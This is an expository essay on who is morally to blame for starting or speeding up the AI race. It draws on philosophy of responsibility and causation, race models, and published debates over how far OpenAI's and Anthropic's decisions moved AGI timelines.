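# Responsibility for starting or intensifying AI races

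## What it means to start or intensify an AI race, and to be to blame for it

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will get there first. Companies in the United States and China now compete to build ever more capable systems, and many observers worry that the hurry leaves too little time to make those systems safe. Some blame the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, the launch of ChatGPT, safety researchers whose methods made AI more useful, companies that give their models away, and politicians and executives who describe AI development as a contest with China. The accused tend to answer that they meant well, that nobody could have known, or that somebody else would soon have done the same.

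Judging these charges requires defining a race and deciding when someone is to blame for one and whether faster AI development is bad.

### The technology and the main events

The prize in the race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. AGI's expected arrival date is called the timeline. An act accelerates AI if it makes that date earlier than it would otherwise have been.

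Most of the systems in the race are large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. A network is in effect a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the predictions become good. Developers have found that these models improve fairly steadily with scaling, which means using more data and computing power. Scaling matters to the race because it lets developers buy progress with money. A latecomer with enough chips can go a long way towards catching up without any new ideas of its own.

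A newly trained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Many companies keep the model's weights private and sell access to it. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back.

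Critics have tied each of these acts to the race or to its speed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI, a non-profit |
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, publish an influential version of RLHF |
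| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers, and its weights soon leak |
| November 2024 | A commission that advises the US Congress recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model |
| September 2026 | The press quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |

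### What makes a competition a race

Competition between firms mostly benefits their customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reserve the term "technological race" for competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever develops the technology first. They contrast its dangers with a price war, which can ruin sellers' margins and still leave the public better off. Suppose instead that one AI company cuts its safety testing to ship sooner. Its rivals now expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. The companies end up in about the same positions as before, but their products are riskier, and some of the added risk falls on people who never bought the products and so cannot punish the seller.

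Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies bear the consequences of selling dangerous drugs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, found few such constraints on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions against assuming that competition always lowers safety, since liability or the commercial value of a reliable system can encourage developers to make their systems safer. The harm a race does therefore depends partly on the rules around it, so people who could have set better rules but did not may share the blame.

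A field can move quickly without a race, for example because chips are cheap and its researchers are curious. Roughly, a developer is racing if it would slow down on learning that its rivals had stopped. A race does not need a finishing line. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race, in which firms hurry merely to stay ahead. They also concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers by learning from the pioneers' research, in which case the pressure to hurry weakens.

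Because fear drives a race, a false belief about a rival can start or intensify one as readily as a true belief. A speech can do damage before any race has begun. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, accordingly treat the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race.

### Starting a race and making it worse

Starting a race means creating such competition. Intensifying one means adding rivals, speed, stakes or pressure on safety to a race that already exists. The distinction is somewhat blurry because a laboratory cannot race alone. The first entrant creates at most something for others to fear, and the second turns that fear into a competition, so it is a little odd to ask which of them started it.

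*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how some of the ways of intensifying a race work. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. Teams may also mind who wins, which the model represents as enmity *e*. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care if a rival succeeds, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

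When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. The same cut adds a risk of disaster of *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. The two balance when the safety level *s* is *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. If *µ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which makes the chance of disaster 50%, while five teams choose one fifth, which makes it 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions and five run a 60% risk.

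These figures separate the effect of more rivals (a higher *n*) from that of higher perceived stakes (roughly, a higher *e*), although they are not forecasts. In the model, teams provoke carelessness in one another. More rivals generally raise the risk, but an extra team can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* extends the analysis and finds that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner.

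*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on the effect of speed. Participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development more often. If laboratories behave the same way, a leader that speeds ahead makes others reckless, even if it takes every precaution itself. That is a big assumption, because laboratories, unlike the participants, have lawyers, investors and a reputation to consider.

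One act can affect an AI race in several ways. A founder who sets up an unusually careful laboratory adds a rival but may also make the field more careful. A senator who warns of defeat by China raises the stakes without building anything. Anyone who accuses someone of starting or intensifying a race should specify which of these effects they mean.

### Causing, being to blame, and putting things right

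In one sense, being responsible for something just means having caused it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket, which can be responsible for a breakdown though nobody would blame it. Blameworthiness requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that if someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, they have caused it, but we may doubt that they are to blame.

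Remedial responsibility, the responsibility for putting things right, is another kind. It often falls on the guilty, but it can also fall on people who caused a harm innocently, profited from it, or are best placed to help. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing various AI risks, defining responsibility by who can act, who should, and whose inaction would let the harm happen. The experts placed most of it on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, but this doesn't show who started the race.

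Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if they had control over it and either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. The act must also have been wrong in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and so starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If someone shoved John's hand onto the button, he lacked control. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless he works at the gym, threw away the manual and ignored the warning sign, in which case he is at fault for not knowing. If he pressed the button to save Mary from an incoming bullet, he did nothing wrong.

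Each part of this is hard to apply to AI. Companies often say that competition forced them to act. This pressure is closer to a threat than to a shove, and on Aristotle's view a threat lessens blame without removing it. Philosophers also disagree about how much John has to foresee. Some think he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough if he believed someone might get hurt. A founder in 2015 who expected some sort of dangerous competition, but nothing like ChatGPT, would meet the second standard but not the first. Philosophers are similarly split over ignorance. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland 2020) describes volitionists as holding that we are culpable for our ignorance only if we were aware that we ought to find out more, and attributionists as holding that it is enough if the ignorance came from not caring.

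### Is acceleration a harm?

If AI that arrives sooner is better for everyone, a person who accelerated it may not deserve any blame.

The usual argument against acceleration is that it leaves researchers and legislators less time. Researchers need time to learn how to make powerful systems do what people intend, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that speed threatens both cautious development and society's adaptation to the resulting systems. Legislators face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Because capabilities grow faster than evidence about their risks, regulating early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that some problems besides safety could be left to a well-behaved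 superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, but argue that many others need work beforehand.

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under current practice, and less than 10% with pragmatic mitigations. In the survey, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) focuses on extinction and considers a 10% chance of it reason enough to halt.

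However, extra time is more useful at some points than at others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as AI advances, for instance by half with each unit of capability gained. Stronger models can also make safety research more productive. A late pause may therefore improve safety more than an early pause of the same length, though everyone has to survive the earlier hazards first. If an act in 2015 left the world with one less year to prepare, that year might have been fairly unproductive for safety research.

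Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for developing superintelligence quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. In one example, people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if AI ended ageing. If launching immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, some delay is often worthwhile, but typically only a matter of years.

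This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. The calculation also counts only people now alive, and Bostrom cautioned, when posting the paper online, that it leaves out other factors that affect which timeline is best overall. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper ignores future generations, misdescribes what most people want, and never mentions their consent. His claim about what people want has some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though the question as reported did not mention a much longer life as a possible benefit.

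Another argument for speed is that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead. Even if this is true, it can only defend people who join a race already under way or who reasonably expect one, not whoever started the race.

Even if Bostrom is right, much of the question remains. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast towards AGI, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A leader with rivals a few weeks behind will find it very hard to pause. So a person can welcome the speed and still blame whoever raised the enmity, or lowered the standard of care, to the point where nobody dares to stop. We can also still ask who caused the race, though now in order to give credit. And good results do not settle what someone deserves for acting as they did. A founder who believed that the work endangered everyone, saw no justification for it, and went ahead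 for the money is a poor candidate for praise even if all goes well. Some philosophers tie blame to what the agent believed, and on their view John is still to blame even if the fall happened to save Mary from a bullet he never saw.

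## Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, told The New York Times (2023) that a part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This argument is common. According to Wink (2025), Sam Altman argued widely that if OpenAI did not race towards superintelligence, Google or China would.

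Set out premise by premise, this replacement argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Research towards AGI was coming anyway.
2. If the accused had not taken a particular step, another actor would soon have taken it.
3. An act that makes no difference does no harm.
4. So the accused is not to blame.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if someone else would soon have taken the same step, taking it first at least makes it happen earlier. The argument also rests on the assumption that people are to blame only for harm they cause, which would excuse a drunk driver who happens to hit nobody.

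Another reason to be suspicious of the argument is that it would excuse too much. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who works on chemical weapons. The scientist wishes his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused. A hired killer or someone running a gas chamber at Belsen could offer the same excuse, since there is always someone else willing to do the work, but few of us would accept it from them. Glover still thinks the argument is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

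Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not refute the scientist's argument, because a full description of what the scientist does includes the fact that a replacement is waiting. Asking what would happen if everyone with a replacement waiting took the job gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone. We could ignore what other people will do, but a country that reasoned that way might disarm alone and be destroyed.

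### When a cause makes no difference

The claim that a replaceable act makes no difference relies on the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. *The Causal and the Moral* (Sartorio 2003) describes an assassin who shoots a victim while a backup waits. If the assassin had not fired, the backup would have, and the victim would have died at about the same time. The assassin's shot therefore fails the but-for test, though it plainly killed the victim. Philosophers call cases like this, in which one cause acts before a backup cause can, pre-emption.

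In overdetermination, by contrast, several causes operate at once and each is enough to produce the outcome. Two rocks hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. If only one had hit, the window would still have broken, so neither rock passes the test, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed.

Most of the disputed steps in AI look like pre-emption, because one company launches a product while its rivals are still preparing theirs. Overdetermination better describes periods when several companies invest heavily at once and any one of them alone would have alarmed the rest.

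Another of Sartorio's cases offers the companies a better defense. A runaway train is heading for someone stuck on the rails. A bystander flips a switch that sends the train onto a side track, but the tracks rejoin before they reach the victim, who dies. Flipping the switch seems not to have caused the death, because it contributed no more than leaving the switch alone would have. If AGI was already on its way, perhaps OpenAI likewise affected only how it would be developed.

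This comparison understates the companies' responsibility. The train will arrive without further help, whereas AI research stops when people stop funding and doing it. A company that raises billions, hires researchers and trains a model is more like the assassin, who supplies the bullet.

A definition of harm under which the assassin did not harm the man he shot dead is a poor basis for an excuse. The defender might rely on such a definition by conceding that the assassin caused the death but denying that this harmed the victim, since he ended up no worse off than he would have been anyway.

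Sometimes an act does make a difference, but one too small to notice. In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover's principle of divisibility holds that where harm is a matter of degree, a person who does a hundredth of it is responsible for that hundredth, even if nobody could perceive it by itself. The principle covers someone who runs a heater during a power shortage and so prolongs everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. It would also cover a research paper that brings AGI forward by four days, since 100 such papers would together bring it forward by more than a year.

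Parfit (1984), in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", argues that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each individual act. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The New Statesman (2025) retells his case of the Harmless Torturers, in which 1,000 torturers each press a button that very slightly turns up the current on all of 1,000 victims. The victims end up in severe pain, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

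### Taking a step early

Hastening an event differs both from causing one that would never have happened otherwise and from changing nothing. Nearly every killing hastens a death that would have come anyway, but we don't excuse the killer, because the victim loses the years in between.

Suppose a step towards AGI was due in year 10 and a company takes it in year 7. It would be unfair to blame the company for everything that follows from the step, since most of it would have happened anyway from year 10. The harm the company caused is the loss of those three years, plus anything else that makes taking the step in year 7 worse than taking it in year 10.

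Suppose preparation during the three lost years would have lowered the risk of a disaster by one percentage point a year, from 20% in year 7 to 17% in year 10. The company has then added three points to the risk, not 20. If nobody would have used the extra years to prepare, it has added nothing. The gains to people who benefit from having the technology three years sooner should be weighed against any added risk.

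The manner of a launch should be counted separately from its date. Suppose the company launches in a way that panics its rivals into skipping their safety tests, which adds another five points of risk, while a launch in year 10 would have been calm. The risk is now 25% instead of 17%, with five points of the increase due to the manner of the launch and three to its date. The defense that someone else would have launched by year 10 applies to those five points only if they would have launched in the same way.

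This can also work in the company's favour. If the only firm ready in year 10 would have been a reckless one running a 22% risk, a careful company that runs a 20% risk in year 7 has made the world slightly safer by hurrying. Altman's remark about Google and China is best read as this kind of claim. Supporting such a claim takes a good deal of evidence, because the company needs to know both how fast and how careful its replacement would have been.

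### George the chemist

Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, describes someone who has all this evidence. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, jobs are scarce, and his wife has to work, which causes strain that is damaging their small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses the job, it will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

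Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on overall welfare, have to say that George would obviously be right to take the job. Williams doubts that this could be obvious. In his view, utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. The fact that someone else would do the research if George refused does not settle whether he may do it himself.

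Glover is less sympathetic. He discusses a principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. Someone who lives by this avoids taking part in wrongdoing, but other people may well suffer as a result. Glover suspects that the principle attracts us because we confuse judging acts with judging people, so that when we admire someone for refusing, we conclude that refusing was right. But blame is a judgment of people. Even if Glover is right about what George should do, a chemist who took the same job without qualms would reveal something unpleasant about himself, whether or not someone else would have taken it.

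Glover prefers to attack the excuse by pointing to side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do something useful instead, and if he refuses on principle, he may make such work a little less respectable. If he accepts, colleagues who value his opinion may think better of the work. Williams finds such effects implausible in George's case, since hardly anyone is watching George and the other candidates have probably made up their minds. Glover mostly agrees about obscure scientists but thinks the effects would be different for someone like Bertrand Russell.

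Most of the people accused of starting the AI race are closer to Russell. When a well-known researcher or investor founds a laboratory, others take it as a sign that AGI is possible and that they should hurry. Glover describes spirals of this kind, such as a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives the next a reason to sell. The belief that somebody else will build AGI can spiral too, because it becomes more likely to be true as more companies act on it.

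### Three firms, each with the same excuse

Suppose that several firms were ready to take the step in the year 7 case. If firms A, B and C all held back, the step would happen in year 10, but A takes it in year 7.

| When the firms are ready | If A alone had held back | If all three had held back |
|---|---|---|
| A in year 7, B and C not before year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| All three in year 7 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
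| A in year 7, B in year 8, C in year 9 | Year 8 | Year 10 |

If A is the only firm ready, the world loses three years because of A's act. If all three firms are ready in year 7, A can truthfully say that holding back would not have gained anyone a day, and B or C could have said the same if it had acted instead. If the firms become ready at different times, then under the but-for test A is responsible for one lost year and nobody is responsible for the other two.

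The harm here can't easily be divided up as it was with the beans. Glover applies his principle only to harms that grow by degrees, and contrasts them with elections, where a surplus vote adds nothing to the victory. A third firm that is ready on the same day is like the surplus vote. Parfit's approach fits better because it is based on what the three firms did together, which was to take away three years.

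A firm also rarely knows that its rivals are ready. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B or C will launch in year 7 and a 30% chance that nobody else will before year 10. If A launches in year 7, it brings the first launch forward by an expected 0.9 years, or about eleven months. A's excuse gets better only as it becomes more certain that a rival would have launched then anyway, and companies have an interest in believing this.

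Sartorio explains why the excuse is flawed even when it is certain that someone else would have done it. In Sartorio's example, two workers at a chemical plant sit in separate rooms, each with a button. A chemical has leaked, and the plant will explode unless both buttons are pressed at once, so neither worker can prevent the explosion alone. They have no time to talk, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each keeps reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

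In a variant of the case, a machine controls the second button and jams. Sartorio argues that the lone worker who keeps reading did not cause that explosion, since pressing the first button would have achieved nothing. Otherwise we would also have to say that an engine maker causes a child to drown by not supplying the engine for a rescue boat that nobody was building. What the first worker's inaction causes can hardly depend on whether a person or a machine failed at the second button, so neither of the two magazine readers individually caused the explosion at their plant.

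Sartorio thinks the workers are still responsible for the explosion. If they were not, each worker's wrong would cancel the other's, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because both behaved badly. Their joint failure to press the two buttons caused it, and each shares the responsibility for that failure. The worker with the jammed machine is to blame for not trying, but not for the explosion. Sartorio notes that Parfit seems to disagree and to think it makes no moral difference whether a person or a mechanism controls the second button.

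The three firms are in much the same position as the magazine readers. Each firm's excuse is that the others were willing to do the same thing. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, suspects that something like this happened with ChatGPT. He expects that the team behind it thought someone else would launch such a product if they didn't, while the people most likely to do so were also safety-minded researchers who were telling themselves the same thing.

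The firms differ from the workers in two ways. A worker loses nothing by pressing a button, whereas a company that stops alone may lose its staff and investors, which does reduce its responsibility. But the companies can talk to each other, and the workers could not. A company that never offers to stop if its rivals do is like a worker who doesn't press the button, while one that makes the offer publicly and finds no rival willing has come fairly close to pressing it.

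### Was OpenAI's path inevitable?

"The race would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse if the reason is that other people were choosing to race, and a better one if the reason is something more like the jammed machine. Two writers who know OpenAI well disagree about which it was.

The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that, in Wink's summary, nobody else anywhere could have done what OpenAI did, at least not at the time. One Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received over $1 billion without a clear purpose. Hao also stresses how peculiar OpenAI's leaders were. IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* reports that she describes Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, as a deep learning absolutist, convinced that a big enough network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. Altman saw scaling as the fastest way to dominate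 the field. Hao concludes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable", and that the race to scale could only have started where it did.

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, replies that she does not take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years. Many more companies and universities could afford it by then, and somebody would presumably have tried.

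Ngo and Hao are partly addressing different claims. Ngo takes Hao to mean that large language models could only have arisen from OpenAI, but the passage he quotes is about the models' enormous costs and the race to make them bigger. Falling prices are a good reason to think that someone would eventually have trained a large language model, but a much weaker reason to think that someone would have spent billions on it before the price fell.

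Hao also doubts that AGI research itself was inevitable. She told Drilled that the scientists who founded the field in 1956 chose to try to replicate human intelligence. In her book she cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technologies are not inevitable and that progress depends on a collective belief that they are worth advancing. Neon Vagabond's *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* calls this confused. Even if Hao is right, her argument counts less against OpenAI than it might seem, because no single company can withdraw a collective belief. Humanity may have been able to avoid AGI research even if no single laboratory could have prevented it, just as no single worker could have prevented the explosion.

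Simultaneous discovery would support Ngo's view, because if several groups reach the same idea without hearing of one another's work, any one of them was probably replaceable. One commenter on the forum post *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* said that Hinton is one of the few people who cannot say that someone else would have done it. But several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the training method that Hinton helped to make famous in 1986, so this judgement may be too harsh.

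The idea of scaling also had more than one source. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote an unpublished document favouring it around 2018. The computer scientist Richard Sutton published an essay along similar lines. In 2019 Jan Leike argued to DeepMind's safety team, for similar reasons, that AGI might be about six years away. But having the idea did not guarantee funding for it. Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind apart from Shane Legg was sympathetic.

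Google's unused capability is harder to interpret. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 and had still not released it widely when ChatGPT appeared. If Google already had a launch date in mind, OpenAI only brought the chatbot boom forward from that date. If Google did not intend to release the model, Hao is right and the launch was OpenAI's own contribution. A rival's ability to act is not evidence that it would have acted. Anthropic could have released its model Claude before ChatGPT, and Ngo credits it with not doing so.

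It also matters where a rival's capability came from. DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models, and it started building its own first large one in 2020, after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and pressed for it. DeepMind might have built one later without him. But a company cannot prove that it was replaceable by citing a competitor that its own work prompted to act.

The same caution applies to the companies that have since caught up. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) cites an index of AI capabilities on which Meta's Llama 3.1 came within a point of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 a year later. With followers that close, someone else would quite plausibly have soon taken any given step in 2025. But their closeness is much weaker evidence about 2019, because Meta and xAI were chasing something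 that OpenAI had already shown to work. The replacement argument therefore becomes more convincing as a race goes on, and is weakest as a defense of the people who started it.

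## Estimating how far one decision moved the timeline

The strength of the replacement argument depends on how long the replacement would have taken. The charge against OpenAI is far more serious if nobody else would have launched a chatbot as good as ChatGPT for five years than if a rival would have done so a month later. Several people have estimated such gaps, and their figures for OpenAI range from one week to seven years, largely because they are estimating different things.

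### What an estimate involves

An estimate has to compare the decision with a specific alternative. "What if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT?" doesn't specify one, because OpenAI might have kept the model private for good, delayed its release until GPT-4 was ready in March 2023, or never existed. Removing the whole company would change far more than delaying one product by four months.

The estimate also needs a measure, usually the date of AGI. The date of a product is easier to guess but matters less. Someone worried about carelessness might prefer the number of rivals, and someone worried about safety research might prefer the time in which people can usefully prepare. A decision can change one of these measures without changing another. For example, a launch might bring in ten new competitors without changing the date of AGI.

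The act then has to affect the outcome through some channel. Money buys chips and staff. Talented people move into AI. Rivals learn from a successful product that an idea works, so they spend less time testing ideas that don't. Public attention increases all three, but it also alerts legislators, who may slow development. For each channel, the estimator has to subtract the money, talent, ideas and attention that would have arrived anyway.

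### The cost of releasing ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success, and he gave an unusually explicit estimate of ChatGPT's effect. He thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

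Christiano found this unreasonable. He argued that the public had underestimated language models and that something would soon have corrected the mistake, probably GPT-4 at the latest. He thought it better to ask how much investment had been moved forward, and by how long. He also objected that Habryka's way of counting could attribute billions each to OpenAI's existence, Google's early caution about scaling, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the original GPT-3, and that the total would soon far exceed the amount by which AI investment could have varied.

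In reply, Habryka guessed that investment in AI in 2023, broadly defined, would be $200–500 billion. Investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depended on which products took off. That came to $50–125 billion, so his $10 billion estimate attributed 8–20% of it to ChatGPT. He thought that share was about right for by far the most successful AI product to date.

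With totals this large, much of the disagreement went away. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of $200–500 billion, and Christiano readily accepted that ChatGPT had raised investment by that much. He guessed that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he put the effect of the release at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to fund AGI work directly, unlike most AI investment, so he weighted each dollar three to five times as heavily. He also saw a small chance that the launch had made a huge difference to the race, and expected the extra investment to attract more. The nearest ends of the two ranges differ by only a factor of two, which is close for a dispute of this kind. But neither man had data on how much more progress comes from a dollar spent on AGI,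 and Habryka described his earlier guess about it as random.

Christiano also conceded that variances, not effect sizes, must sum to 100%. Suppose that investment typically departs from its expected level by $100 billion, which gives a variance of 100², or 10,000 in units of billions of dollars squared. A factor that moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so there is room for a hundred independent factors of that size, not ten. Their effects total $1,000 billion if we ignore direction, but most of that cancels out because some factors push investment up and others push it down.

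When causes depend on one another, their contributions can add up to more than 100%. ChatGPT could not have launched without both a good language model and a large supply of chips. On the but-for test, the chipmaker and the model's developers each count as having caused the whole effect. So an accused company can't defend itself just by pointing out that other people's contributions already add up to 100%.

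Both men suspected that other things mattered more than the date. Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AGI laboratories, and thought regulation would be much harder once both were committed to AI. Another commenter replied that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't.

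### How the answer changes with the assumptions

A simple illustration comes close to Christiano's figures, though he did not give a formula for turning dollars into weeks. Suppose that each doubling of yearly investment improves AI capability by the same amount, and that investment doubles every year. A lasting 2% rise in investment then puts it ahead of schedule by log₂(1.02) ≈ 0.029 years, or about 1.5 weeks, and a lasting 5% rise puts it ahead by 3.7 weeks. More generally, if investment doubles every *D* years, a lasting rise by a fraction *r* brings AGI forward by *D* × log₂(1 + *r*) years.

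The table changes one part of this illustration at a time, except in the last two rows. None of the figures is a forecast.

| Assumption | AGI comes earlier by |
|---|---|
| Lasting rise of 2–5%, investment doubles yearly | 1.5–3.7 weeks |
| Half of the extra money would have come anyway | 0.7–1.9 weeks |
| Investment doubles every six months | 0.7–1.8 weeks |
| Investment doubles every two years | 3.0–7.3 weeks |
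| Each extra dollar counts three to five times | 4.4–16.8 weeks |
| The rise lasts one year, capability depends on all spending so far, and AGI is five years away | 4–10 hours |
| Instead of adding 2–5%, the launch cuts the doubling time from 12 months to 11, with five doublings left | 5 months |

Habryka's multiplier alone produces roughly his answer, but the estimate also depends on total AI investment. One commenter thought he had inflated that total, since a technology company that really invested $50 billion a year in AI would have to employ about 55,000 people on it. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives a total of $150 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a 7% increase and shift the timeline by nearly five weeks.

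The estimate depends most on whether the launch caused a brief burst of spending, a permanently higher level of spending, or faster growth in spending. If the launch only brought forward excitement that GPT-4 would have caused a few months later, it may have sped up AGI by only hours or days. An estimate of five months may be too low if the launch started a self-reinforcing boom.

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, which is about ten doublings in less than five years, or an average of at least one every six months. If ChatGPT had nothing to do with this growth, a lasting rise of 2–5% brought the timeline forward by only about a week. If ChatGPT helped to cause the growth, the 2–5% rise is the wrong thing to measure.

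### From an earlier product to an earlier AGI

People have given larger estimates for larger acts. In 2023 Eli Tyre, a contributor to LessWrong, guessed that without OpenAI the world would have waited another three to seven years for something like ChatGPT, though he stressed that he was eyeballing the number. OpenAI had bet on scaling up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and had invested in RLHF. He thought few organisations were in a position to do either, and even fewer would have tried. Taken literally, his estimate means a comparable chatbot would otherwise have appeared between late 2025 and late 2029.

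The reception of GPT-3 gives this some support. Gwern Branwen, an early advocate of scaling, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met with "much scoffing" when it appeared in May 2020. Critics thought it absurd to train a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better benchmark scores. People who considered the experiment a waste of money after seeing the results probably wouldn't have paid for it beforehand.

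The upper end of Tyre's range is harder to believe. At the pace of Moore's law, the same training run costs about an eleventh as much after seven years, and several researchers outside OpenAI already had the idea of scaling by 2019. A seven-year delay would require all of them to keep failing to find funding while the experiment became cheap.

In 2023, Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, similarly guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months over a period of about nine months. His main reason was that OpenAI had probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without competition from Anthropic. He saw almost nobody else close to the two companies' level of deployed capability at the time, so he rejected the argument that a crowded field made Anthropic replaceable.

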